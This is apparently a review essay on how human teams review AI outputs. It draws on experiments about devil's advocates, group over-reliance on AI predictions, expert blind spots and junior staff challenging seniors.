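Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal conflict, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. The researchers advise managers to use the method only in teams that already value critical thinking, and caution that it may help less when the hidden profile is stronger.

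Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had less success with a related method, which they tested in *Information sampling and group decision making*. Each of three group members argued for one candidate and against the other two. According to Nicholson and colleagues, these groups brought up more unshared information than groups that discussed freely, but their decisions were no better.

Research by Charlan Nemeth and co-workers suggests that dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues summarise these experiments as showing that people exposed to a dissenting view, especially from a minority, produce more, better and more creative solutions. But many participants in such studies were alone when they encountered the dissent, for example on a sheet of paper, and a live argument may have different effects.

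A reviewer who actually thinks an output is wrong usually has a reason, such as a fact the others lack, whereas an appointed critic may have no such fact and can only press colleagues to explain themselves. The 62% success rate in the pilot experiment came from groups in which one member had independently reached the right answer, and appointing a critic would not give a group such a member. Appointing one is therefore best seen as a fallback for teams whose members all agree.

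### Conditions that help a team use its differences

The order of a discussion affects whether a group finds the right answer. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which face-to-face groups exchanged either their facts or their preferences first. Of the groups that began with facts, 40% solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% of those that began with preferences. In a version without live discussion, 61% of people who didn't know the others' preferences found the right answer, compared with 28% of those who did. Knowing the preferences made people less likely to find the right answer even when one of those preferences was correct.

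Reviewers can still form a view beforehand, since groups in the pilot experiment benefited when members arrived with different views. A team could have both advantages if members record a verdict privately and then open the meeting by sharing what each of them noticed.

Members also need to know who knows what. Nicholson and colleagues list an experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum in which making this clearer improved the exchange of information and the decisions. A chair could therefore tell everyone that one member has checked the statutes and another the arithmetic, and ask each to report. By contrast, making groups accountable to an outside audience did not improve the exchange of information or the decisions.

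For discussion to help, disagreement has to be acceptable. In a study by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, which Nicholson and colleagues also cite, groups that had come to value independent and critical thought did better on a hidden profile than groups that had come to value consensus. Accepting disagreement may matter most for junior members, who can find it hard to contradict a senior colleague.

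Familiarity among members seems to help a group when each member knows something different. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups of three to identify the suspect in a fictional crime. Groups of strangers were the most likely to be right when every member had all the evidence, but groups in which at least two people knew each other did better when each member held unique clues. The researchers attribute this to strangers combining their opinions while acquaintances pooled their information. A new mixed team may therefore need time together before it benefits from its members' differences.

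Written records can help people use information they already have. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* reports an experiment in which people who listed and organised all the information about the options were more likely to identify the best and the worst. The participants made individual decisions, so the experiment tested how people weigh facts rather than whether they share them.

Nicholson and colleagues tested another exercise in two studies of a hiring decision. They asked groups to imagine that their choice had turned out badly, give reasons for the failure, and then reconsider. The exercise improved the exchange of information and the decisions. A review team might adapt it by assuming that a model's output contains a serious error and asking each member to say, based on what they know, where the error is most likely to be.

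## What happens when the team can see the AI's answer

The teams in the experiments on discussion had only the material and their own opinions to work from. People who review an AI output have usually also seen the AI's answer before they start talking. That answer can keep a team from making a mistake, but if the answer is wrong, every member may copy it.

### How the answer enters the discussion

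*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examines the chat logs of 92 small groups that could see an AI's prediction while they discussed criminal defendants. Many groups started from the prediction, and some spent the whole discussion on whether it was reasonable. In other groups, members formed their own view first and then cited the AI's agreement to convince the rest. Some groups that could not agree adopted the AI's prediction.

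Each of these habits can let an error through. A group that starts from the AI's answer may look only at the facts that bear on it. When the AI agrees with one member, that member seems to have an extra supporter, even if the AI has added no new facts. People seem to treat this support much as they would a human's. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found no significant difference between human and AI advisers in how people weighed a majority's opinion against its accuracy. Using the AI as a tiebreaker is the worst habit for a review team, because the group then uses the AI's answer to settle a doubt about that same answer.

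One member's firm objection could still persuade a group to reject the AI's prediction. In one group, a member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups tend to accept the AI's prediction when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and to reject it when one member strongly disagrees.

### Groups and individuals judging reoffending risk

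The chat logs come from an early direct test of whether groups use AI advice better than individuals do. The 326 participants, all laypeople working online, read short profiles of real Florida defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The AI was COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to estimate this risk.

Ninety-three participants worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups. The groups started with three members, but dropouts left 43 of them with two. Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. They then judged six more without feedback. The AI's prediction appeared alongside each profile, so nobody formed an opinion before seeing it. Group members had to chat until they all chose the same answer.

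| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the AI when it was right (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Gave the correct final answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not. Individuals caught 47% of the AI's wrong predictions, while groups caught 32%. Groups also rejected fewer correct predictions.

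The two effects nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right about only 56.7% of the defendants in the pool. At that accuracy, less under-reliance added about 7 percentage points to the groups' score (0.567 × 13), and more over-reliance subtracted about 6 (0.433 × 15). If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have beaten individuals by about 10 points while still missing more of its errors. In that case, anyone who tracked only final accuracy would conclude that the groups were better reviewers.

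Voting alone does not explain the groups' over-reliance. If three people each follow a wrong prediction 53% of the time, and their choices are independent, a majority will follow it about 54% of the time. The groups followed wrong predictions 68% of the time, so something about the discussion, such as using the AI as a tiebreaker, probably made them rely on it more.

Groups did have some advantages. Individuals were 14 points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap for groups was only 1.8 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI.

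The task was close to guesswork, which limits how far the results apply. In a pilot study, people without the AI were right about 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, so participants had little reason to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Group members were also strangers who met once, in a chat window. The assignment was not fully random, because 22 of the people who worked alone had been assigned to a group but could not form one.

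### Whether mixed groups followed the AI less

Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members thought differently about the task. A few days before the main experiment, every participant had judged eight very similar defendants without AI help. Four were Black and four White, and four faced felony charges while four faced less serious ones. The researchers turned each person's answers into two numbers:

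- r, the share of Black defendants the person expected to reoffend minus the share of White defendants;
- c, the share of felony defendants the person expected to reoffend minus the share of the others.

They then measured how similar two people were with a score from −1 to 1:

Similarity = (r₁r₂ + c₁c₂) ÷ (√(r₁² + c₁²) × √(r₂² + c₂²))

For example, suppose one person expects three of the four Black defendants to reoffend but only one of the four White ones, and three of the four defendants charged with felonies but only one of the four with lesser charges. This gives r = 0.5 and c = 0.5. A second person expects one of the four Black defendants and three of the four White ones to reoffend, and ignores the charge, which gives r = −0.5 and c = 0. Their similarity is −0.71. A group counted as diverse only if every pair of its members scored below zero.

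The 13 diverse groups followed the AI in 60% of cases, about as often as people working alone, while the other 79 groups followed it in 75%. The diverse groups were not reliably more accurate, however. When two profiles were identical except for race, the diverse groups tended to rate the Black defendant as less likely to reoffend, while the other groups treated the two about the same.

Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into these results, because few groups were diverse and the analysis was exploratory. They compared the groups on many measures, so some differences would probably appear by chance. Pairs also meet the definition of a diverse group more easily than trios, since a pair has only one score to check and a trio has three. The diverse groups may therefore have been smaller on average, which could itself affect how often they followed the AI.

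Even if the result holds, it concerns laypeople with opposite leanings rather than people with different skills. Two people who disagree about whether race matters may doubt the AI more without being better able to tell when it is wrong. In the pilot-selection experiment, too, disagreement seldom led a group to the right answer when no member had started with it.

A direct test of expertise would show the same AI answers to groups of experts, groups of novices and mixed groups. Some newer group experiments have studied AI in other roles. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), for instance, tested AI systems as facilitators for groups of three dividing a charity budget, a task with no AI answer to check.

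tested AI systems as facilitators for groups of three who were dividing a charity budget, a task with no model answer to check.

### Groups that answered privately first

A smaller experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave 19 logic puzzles to master's students. Of these students, 22 worked alone and the rest worked in groups of four. The AI was a mock chatbot scripted to give 13 right answers and six wrong ones (68% accuracy). The researchers made its first nine answers correct to build trust.

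Everyone first spent a minute answering each puzzle privately. What came next depended on the condition:

- Individuals saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide.
- "AI-first" groups saw the AI's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it.
- "Group-first" groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and recorded an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had another minute.

Individuals ended at 69%, about the same as the AI alone, but both kinds of group did better. The first column below combines members' private answers, weighted by their confidence.

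| Groups | Private answers | After discussion without AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 58% | Not applicable | 79% |
| Group-first | 50% | 58% | 75% |

These figures are weak evidence about which order is better. The paper's text mentions six groups, but its test statistics match seven (three AI-first and four group-first). The gap between 79% and 75% is less than one puzzle per group. The AI-first groups also started 8 points ahead and had twice as long to consider the AI's answer, and the group-first groups improved more.

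Natali and colleagues suggest that early discussion can entrench a group's view, so that the AI's answer has little influence. In line with this, members of groups that held their discussion before seeing the AI's answer less often gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, but more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. A team whose main job is to catch the AI's errors might accept that tradeoff.

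The researchers conclude that talking to peers improves performance more than AI does. The group-first results do not clearly support this, because discussion alone added 8 points and the step with the AI added another 17. That second step included more discussion, so the AI may not account for the whole 17-point gain. Neither kind of group was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, and the tests treated every puzzle as a separate observation even though the same few groups solved them all. The comparison with individuals is between four people and one, so it does not show that a group does better than four people who answer separately and vote.

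### What could reconcile the two experiments

One difference between the studies is when people formed their own opinion. Natali and colleagues' students committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while Chiang and colleagues' participants saw the prediction from the start. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that face-matching performance dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and it cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Consistent with this, Berger and colleagues found that people who had judged a case first usually kept a correct answer when a wrong AI disagreed.

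The tasks also differed in whether the team could check an answer. Students can check each step of a logic puzzle's solution when one of them explains it, but a team can't use eight facts in a profile to check a prediction about a stranger's next two years. This difference may matter as much as the order, because a reviewer with a correct objection can persuade colleagues only if they can recognise that it is correct.

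The studies conflict partly because they measured over-reliance differently. Natali and colleagues counted it only when someone started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one. Chiang and colleagues counted every agreement with a wrong prediction, including by people who would have made the same mistake unaided. The AI in the puzzle experiment was also more accurate, so following it led to the right answer more often. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same groups both kinds of task and varying whether members answer privately first.

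A wrong AI answer can lead people to make the same mistake even if they never talk. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), a virtual-reality study of drone teams, pooled the votes of eight people who had all received the same wrong guidance under a high workload. The majority was right only 42.6% of the time, worse than chance. Giving more weight to confident members raised this to 54.4%, still far below the best individual's 82.6%. Reviewers therefore have to judge independently of the AI as well as of each other. Seeing colleagues' answers has a similar but milder effect. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), pairs of forecasters who could see each other's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams.

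### When an AI confirms a wrong answer

A person and an AI can agree on a wrong answer, though people often take their agreement as a sign that the answer is right. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed what happens in such cases by running two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before each round, each team picked two AI partners from a pool of 16, whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%.

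On questions teams answered jointly, the players first conferred and answered without help. They then saw both AIs' answers, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and chose a final answer. The players' first answer was right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI partner and 81.7% for the final answer.

The teams made few mistakes overall in using the AIs, but many more when an AI supported the wrong side.

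| Situation | How often the team made the mistake |
|---|---|
| Team was right at first, and switched to a wrong AI answer | 1.7% |
| The same, when both AIs gave the same wrong answer | More than 10% |
| Team was wrong at first, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer | 3.9% |
| The same, when one AI had confirmed the team's wrong answer | 64.5% |

The 64.5% figure shows that when one AI agrees with a team's wrong answer, the team often stays wrong even if a second AI has the right one. It doesn't show that trusting agreement is a bad policy, because it covers only cases in which the agreed answer was wrong, and a team can't tell these apart from cases in which it was right.

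Evidence that players could check sometimes settled disagreements. In one round, one AI gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question. Explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. Confidence scores were much less useful. When players relied on them to revise an answer, the new answer was right only about half the time.

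Skill at the quiz did not predict skill at using the AIs. Teams of middling ability best balanced trust and doubt, while some strong teams ignored good advice and some weak teams accepted bad advice. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were just nine teams. Teams also improved with experience. When the AIs disagreed, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

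Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations or AI partners at random, so they can't show that these caused the differences. Much of the high final accuracy also came from questions that the players could not answer themselves. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had. They then nearly always took an AI's answer, which is closer to asking for help than to reviewing an output.

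### Whether seeing the answer helps people find its errors

Seeing an AI's answer can raise people's overall accuracy without helping them catch its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lay participants who worked individually. The questions covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. The researchers selected questions on which the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, since an organisation would most want a person to check these. Some participants answered unaided, while others saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

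| Questions | Unaided | With the model's two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 46 that the model got right | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| 76 that the model got wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant, but the gain in the second is not. When the model was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Those who did were right in 22% of cases, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions.

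Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But the result is weaker evidence of harm than the 2023 group experiment, because people who saw the model's answers did no worse on the cases it got wrong than people who didn't. People tended to struggle with the same cases as the AI, which Berger and colleagues also found.

The researchers also read individual questions to see when the suggestions helped. A suggestion was most useful when it made checking easier, for example by pointing readers of a long story to the relevant passage. On tedious questions, people tended to rely on a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem. They also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

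Reviewers may do better when they know the subject or have specific things to check. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), lay participants made mistakes more often than tutors when the AI's label was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI help with reviewing court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a claim. Reviewers went through a list of legal requirements with the AI's recommendation for each, and caught most of its mistakes. They generally did better than unaided reviewers or the AI alone.

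Professional reviewers can also reject an AI's correct warnings. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, an AI replaced one of the two people who normally read each scan, and 22 readers then settled 8,732 cases that needed a further decision. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some correct warnings about cancers that were found only later. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as the second reader cut total reading time by about a third but raised the number of these further decisions by 60%.

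### An AI that argues against the AI

If groups rely too heavily on an AI's answer, a second AI could argue against it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* with 350 people in 120 groups, who again assessed reoffending risk. This time, each member made a private prediction before seeing the AI's, then the group discussed the case and voted.

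The researchers deliberately gave the predicting AI a blind spot. They trained it without examples of Black defendants who had few earlier offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. Some groups had no devil's advocate. The rest had a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 that opposed either the AI's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout and opposed the AI handled each message in three steps:

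1. It classified the message as an analysis of the case, a question or something else, and replied only to analyses.
2. It checked whether the analysis supported the AI's prediction.
3. If so, it wrote a sentence or two challenging the reasoning.

Only this version made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). Because the researchers tested four versions, the chance that at least one would reach significance by luck was well above 5%.

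None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, though that was their purpose. One reason may be that the chatbot argued against every prediction, right or wrong. The AI's predictions were correct for 56% of the defendants on average, so more than half of the predictions the chatbot argued against were correct.

Members of the most accurate groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to the information their teammates provided, even though they wrote much more in the chat than members of groups with no devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument caused discomfort. Some participants praised the chatbot's questions, while others began to ignore it when it repeated itself.

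GPT-3.5 is much weaker than current models, so a newer chatbot might argue more persuasively. It might also need better information. The chatbot in the experiment had the defendant's profile, the AI's prediction and the discussion so far, but nothing about the gap in the AI's training data. The researchers suggest that supplying such details could help groups recognise the cases where the AI is least reliable.

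## When a novice's challenge to an expert helps

A junior colleague usually objects because something looks wrong, whereas a chatbot told to object will argue against right and wrong answers alike. Suppose a partner and a trainee at an accounting firm are checking an AI-written report. While the partner thinks about the tax treatment, the trainee sees that a total doesn't match the column above it. Noticing the error helps only if she mentions it and the partner takes her seriously.

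Some errors go uncorrected at each step. If the trainee notices 40% of the errors that the partner missed, mentions half of those and persuades the partner half the time, only 10% of the missed errors get corrected (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). Mentioning everything she noticed would double that figure, even if her skill stayed the same. She will also raise some false alarms, and the report gets worse if the partner accepts them. The evidence on each step comes from separate studies, most of which did not involve AI outputs.

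### What experts overlook

People concentrating on one task often fail to see something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Drew and others in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those had looked straight at it.

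Radiologists can miss signs of disease in the same way they miss gorillas, which they have no reason to look for. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 50 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds of the radiologists failed to report the mass, and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes. Years of experience did not predict who noticed them.

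But novices do not reliably see what experts miss. Drew also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 samples totaling 1,153 people. Overall, 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object or event, a difference that was not statistically significant. The samples varied widely, as these four show.

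| Task | Unexpected event | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers and trainees making a simulated traffic stop | A pistol on the dashboard | 67% | 42% |
| Advanced and basic life-support staff watching a resuscitation | The oxygen supply comes loose | 30% | 20% |
| Nurses with more and less than two years on a ward treating a simulated patient | Signs that the patient is getting worse | 48% | 84% |
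| Anaesthetists and medical students watching a simulated operation | The patient's head moves; a catheter leaks | 32% | 61% |

Ekelund and colleagues expected experts to do better when the event was relevant to their work, but found no clear sign that they did. Novices sometimes do better, possibly because they don't yet know which parts of a scene they can safely ignore and so spread their attention more widely. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Hults and colleagues point out that the nursing study counted looking at a vital sign as noticing it. The radiologists' eye movements show that looking is a poor test of noticing.

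Even if novices notice nearly as much as experts, adding a second expert may be better than adding a novice. If people notice things independently, Ekelund and colleagues' averages imply that an expert and a novice would together notice 65% of unexpected events and two experts would notice 69%, though a novice probably costs less than a second expert.

What reviewers look for may matter more than their seniority. Hults and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals, though they did not test this. Either a novice or an expert with a different assignment could fill that role.

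### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Experts can also overlook a better answer because a familiar one comes to mind first. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet asked strong chess players to find the quickest win in a position that had a famous five-move solution and a less familiar three-move one. All the players quickly found the famous solution and then said they were looking for something shorter. In a related experiment, eye tracking showed that players searching for a shorter solution still looked mainly at the squares involved in the one they had already found.

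The researchers then moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked. They gave this version to weaker players as well.

| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win, famous sequence available | Found the short win, famous sequence blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
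| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

Thinking of a famous sequence reduced strong chess players' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. None of the average players found the short win even when nothing distracted them, so the best person to help a Candidate Master would be another strong player who had not thought of that sequence, rather than an outsider.

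Greater expertise also gives some protection against fixation. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet conclude in *Inflexibility of Experts* that the more expert the chess players were, the less a familiar solution blocked them. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested positions where the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Fixation may therefore be a bigger problem when an answer is good enough to pass than when it is plainly wrong.

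An AI's answer could have the same effect on a reviewer as the famous sequence had on the chess players, by supplying an acceptable idea before the reviewer has looked for others. The chess studies did not test this, or whether a weaker player's question, such as "is there anything on the other side of the board?", would help a stronger player look again. Even after the researchers blocked the famous sequence, players who had already seen it took 78 seconds to find the short win, while similar players who had not seen it took 37 seconds. An expert may therefore need time to reconsider after a challenge.

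### Mixed teams of novices and experts

Usability review offers a more direct test, because evaluators with different levels of experience can review the same interface. Salgado (2017), in *Adaptations to the Heuristic Evaluation (HE) method for novice evaluators*, had nine experts and 18 novices review a Brazilian government health website. They formed seven groups, each with zero to three experts. The group with three experts had no novices, and Salgado judged the other groups against its list of 25 problems.

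| Experts in the group | Different problems reported | Problems also on the standard list |
|---|---|---|
| None (two groups) | 6 and 6 | 2 and 3 |
| One (two groups) | 21 and 12 | 9 and 5 |
| Two (two groups) | 7 and 16 | 1 and 6 |
| Three, with no novices (one group) | 25 | 25 |

Adding one expert to a group of novices seems to have helped a lot, but adding a second did not clearly help more. There were only one or two groups of each kind, so differences between individuals could easily explain this pattern. The results also don't show what the novices contributed to the mixed groups. Salgado asked the experts in those groups to remove false problems novices had reported, so a novice's correct finding would not appear in the final list if an expert rejected it.

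The groups without experts reported five problems that were not on the standard list. These counted as false alarms under Salgado's scoring, but when he and his supervisor checked the website, they found all five were real. An organisation that uses an expert's findings as the answer key will therefore score a novice as wrong every time she catches something the expert missed. To measure the value of challenges, someone has to check the disputed items independently.

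In *Expert vs Novice Evaluators*, Borys and Laskowski report that 26 students and four usability experts gave similar ratings to university websites. The students already knew the websites and had an hour of training. With only four experts, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the groups rate alike. The study also compared only ratings, which can match even when evaluators find different problems. The groups worked separately, so no student could challenge an expert. Nielsen's study of a telephone banking dialogue did count problems, and novices found far fewer than specialists.

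### Novices checking an AI's answers

To challenge an expert who has accepted an AI's answer, a novice has to doubt both the expert and the AI. *AI Knows Best?* compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example whether it recognised the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". The AI labelled the praise correctly 80% of the time. The table averages results across the four versions of the AI display, which showed the label with or without explanations.

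| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 71% | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 54% | 80% | 52% | 70% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 22% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

The AI's wrong labels misled both groups, but novices more than tutors. The tutors more often rejected correct labels. The study's own headline figures for over-reliance, 74% for novices and 66% for tutors, are lower because they include the round without AI. Those figures also count mistakes people would have made anyway. More than half the judgments on these items were wrong even without the AI's label.

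Calling the tutors experts is questionable, since they were 22 years old on average and did no better than the novices when working without AI. The difference between the groups may reflect confidence rather than skill. The result suggests that in a mixed team, the person with more training is more likely to question the AI. A novice who defers to the AI has little basis for challenging an expert who accepts the same wrong answer.

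Text explanations of the AI's reasoning made people follow its labels more often, whether the labels were right or wrong, and did not make people significantly more accurate overall.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors at three levels on 82 difficult hormone-related cases. Without AI, residents (doctors still in training) listed the right disease first in 23% of cases, junior specialists in 35% and the one senior specialist in 66%. The AI was right in 57%. Three residents who saw the AI's output while they worked were right in 49% to 62% of cases.

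But matching a specialist's score with AI help is different from being able to catch the AI's errors. The AI's first diagnosis was wrong in 35 cases. The published percentages show how many of these the doctors got right:

- Five junior specialists first diagnosed each case alone, then saw the AI's output and could revise their answer. Each ended up right in no more than three of the 35 cases.
- Three other junior specialists and the three residents had the AI's output from the start. They were right in between three and 14 of the 35.

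A doctor can doubt the AI's diagnosis without being able to name the correct disease, so these numbers may understate how often the doctors were suspicious. The two groups also contained different people, and nobody worked in a mixed team. Still, the results suggest a senior doctor should be careful about treating a resident's agreement with the AI as a second opinion, because the resident may have taken the diagnosis from the AI.

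The doctors at least had some knowledge of the field. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people checking a model that knew much more than they did. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each person:

1. estimated the probability that each answer was right;
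2. saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always;
3. gave a new estimate;
4. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using generative AI;
5. gave a final estimate.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting every answer would have worked as well as 20 minutes of research.

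On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers, so the research had some use. Many participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the model and took this as support for it. But a non-expert may not know where to look for contradicting evidence. Legal, medical and language experts examined the research questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

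Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged fewer messages with the model were more often right. The researchers suggest that participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy can raise the overall score, but it catches the model's errors only when the person already knows the answer, which will happen less often as models improve.

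The trainee in the accounting example can check the total because she can add, but she would have much more trouble checking a wrong statement about tax law, even with an afternoon to look it up. Both the tutoring study and the study by Recchia and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models make fewer errors, and the remaining ones may be harder for a novice to spot, although neither study tested this.

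### Speaking up to a senior colleague

A novice who notices an error may keep quiet. Researchers have studied this mainly in operating theatres and cockpits, where silence can be fatal and simulators let them script a senior person's mistake.

In *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (2009), Pian-Smith, Simon and colleagues put 40 anaesthesia trainees through simulated operations in which they had reason to question other people's decisions. Trainers then taught them to state their concern and ask for the other person's reasoning, and to challenge again if the answer did not resolve it. In a later simulation, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively. Because the study compared the same people before and after the training, practice with the simulator may explain part of the improvement.

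A randomised experiment with more experienced doctors had a less encouraging result. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016) tested 71 practising anaesthetists, some of whom attended a workshop on speaking up before their simulation. The workshop made no significant difference. Participants described obstacles including uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and fear of the consequences. Getting a second opinion made it easier to speak up.

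Uncertainty about the problem is likely to be an even bigger obstacle for novices. A trainee who finds a paragraph odd, but can't point to something as clear as two numbers that don't match, may fear being asked to explain and wait for someone senior to mention it first. Letting trainees report a doubt without having to prove it could help, but these experiments did not test that.

Rank also affects how people phrase a challenge. Linde (1988), in *The Quantitative Study of Communicative Success*, analysed recordings from aircraft accidents and simulated flights. Junior crew members spoke more indirectly to captains than captains did to them, and indirect suggestions were less likely to succeed. A junior reviewer who says "that's an interesting figure" may mean that the figure is wrong. The study wasn't an experiment, so it can't rule out that crew members spoke more indirectly when they were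 less sure.

Novices who are willing to speak up about AI may still give poor advice about its risks. Kellogg, Lifshitz-Assaf and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI*, interviewed 78 junior consultants who had recently used GPT-4 in an experiment. Senior professionals often learn new technology from younger colleagues, so the researchers asked the consultants how they would deal with managers' concerns about the risks. Many of their suggestions contradicted AI experts' recommendations at the time. The consultants often lacked a deep understanding of what the technology could do. They also tended to suggest changing how people worked on individual projects, rather than changing the AI system or how the whole firm used it.

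These interviews were about general advice on managing risk and did not measure who finds more errors in a particular output. A manager could reasonably act on a junior's report that a cited document doesn't exist and still ask someone else how to prevent invented citations across the firm.

### How much weight to give the challenge

When a novice and an expert disagree and can't immediately settle the question, the team has to decide how much to trust each. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied this with a simple visual task in *Optimally Interacting Minds*. Two people each judged which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked and gave a joint answer.

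The researchers' model describes each person by a sensitivity, which is higher when the person's judgments depend more on the actual difference and less on random error. In the model, people tell each other how confident they are, and the pair chooses the answer with more confidence behind it. If the two people's errors are independent, then:

Joint sensitivity = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

The sum appears because the pair combines both people's evidence, and the division by √2 appears because the pair also combines their random errors. Two independent errors of equal size add up to one √2 (about 1.41) times as large. Each person's errors count equally here because people express confidence relative to their own level of error.

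If the expert's sensitivity is 1.0 and the novice's is s₂, the pair does better than the expert alone only if (1 + s₂) ÷ √2 is greater than 1. The novice's sensitivity must therefore exceed √2 − 1, or about 41% of the expert's. The table gives two examples, with percentages that assume normally distributed errors and a question that the expert alone would get right 84% of the time.

| Novice's sensitivity | Novice alone | Pair sharing confidence | Pair with ideal weights |
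|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% correct | 0.92 (82% correct) | 1.04 (85% correct) |
| 0.6 | 73% correct | 1.13 (87% correct) | 1.17 (88% correct) |

The novice with a sensitivity of 0.3 makes the pair slightly worse than the expert alone, while the novice with 0.6 makes it better. In the experiments, too, pairs with similar sensitivities outperformed their better member, but pairs with very different sensitivities did not.

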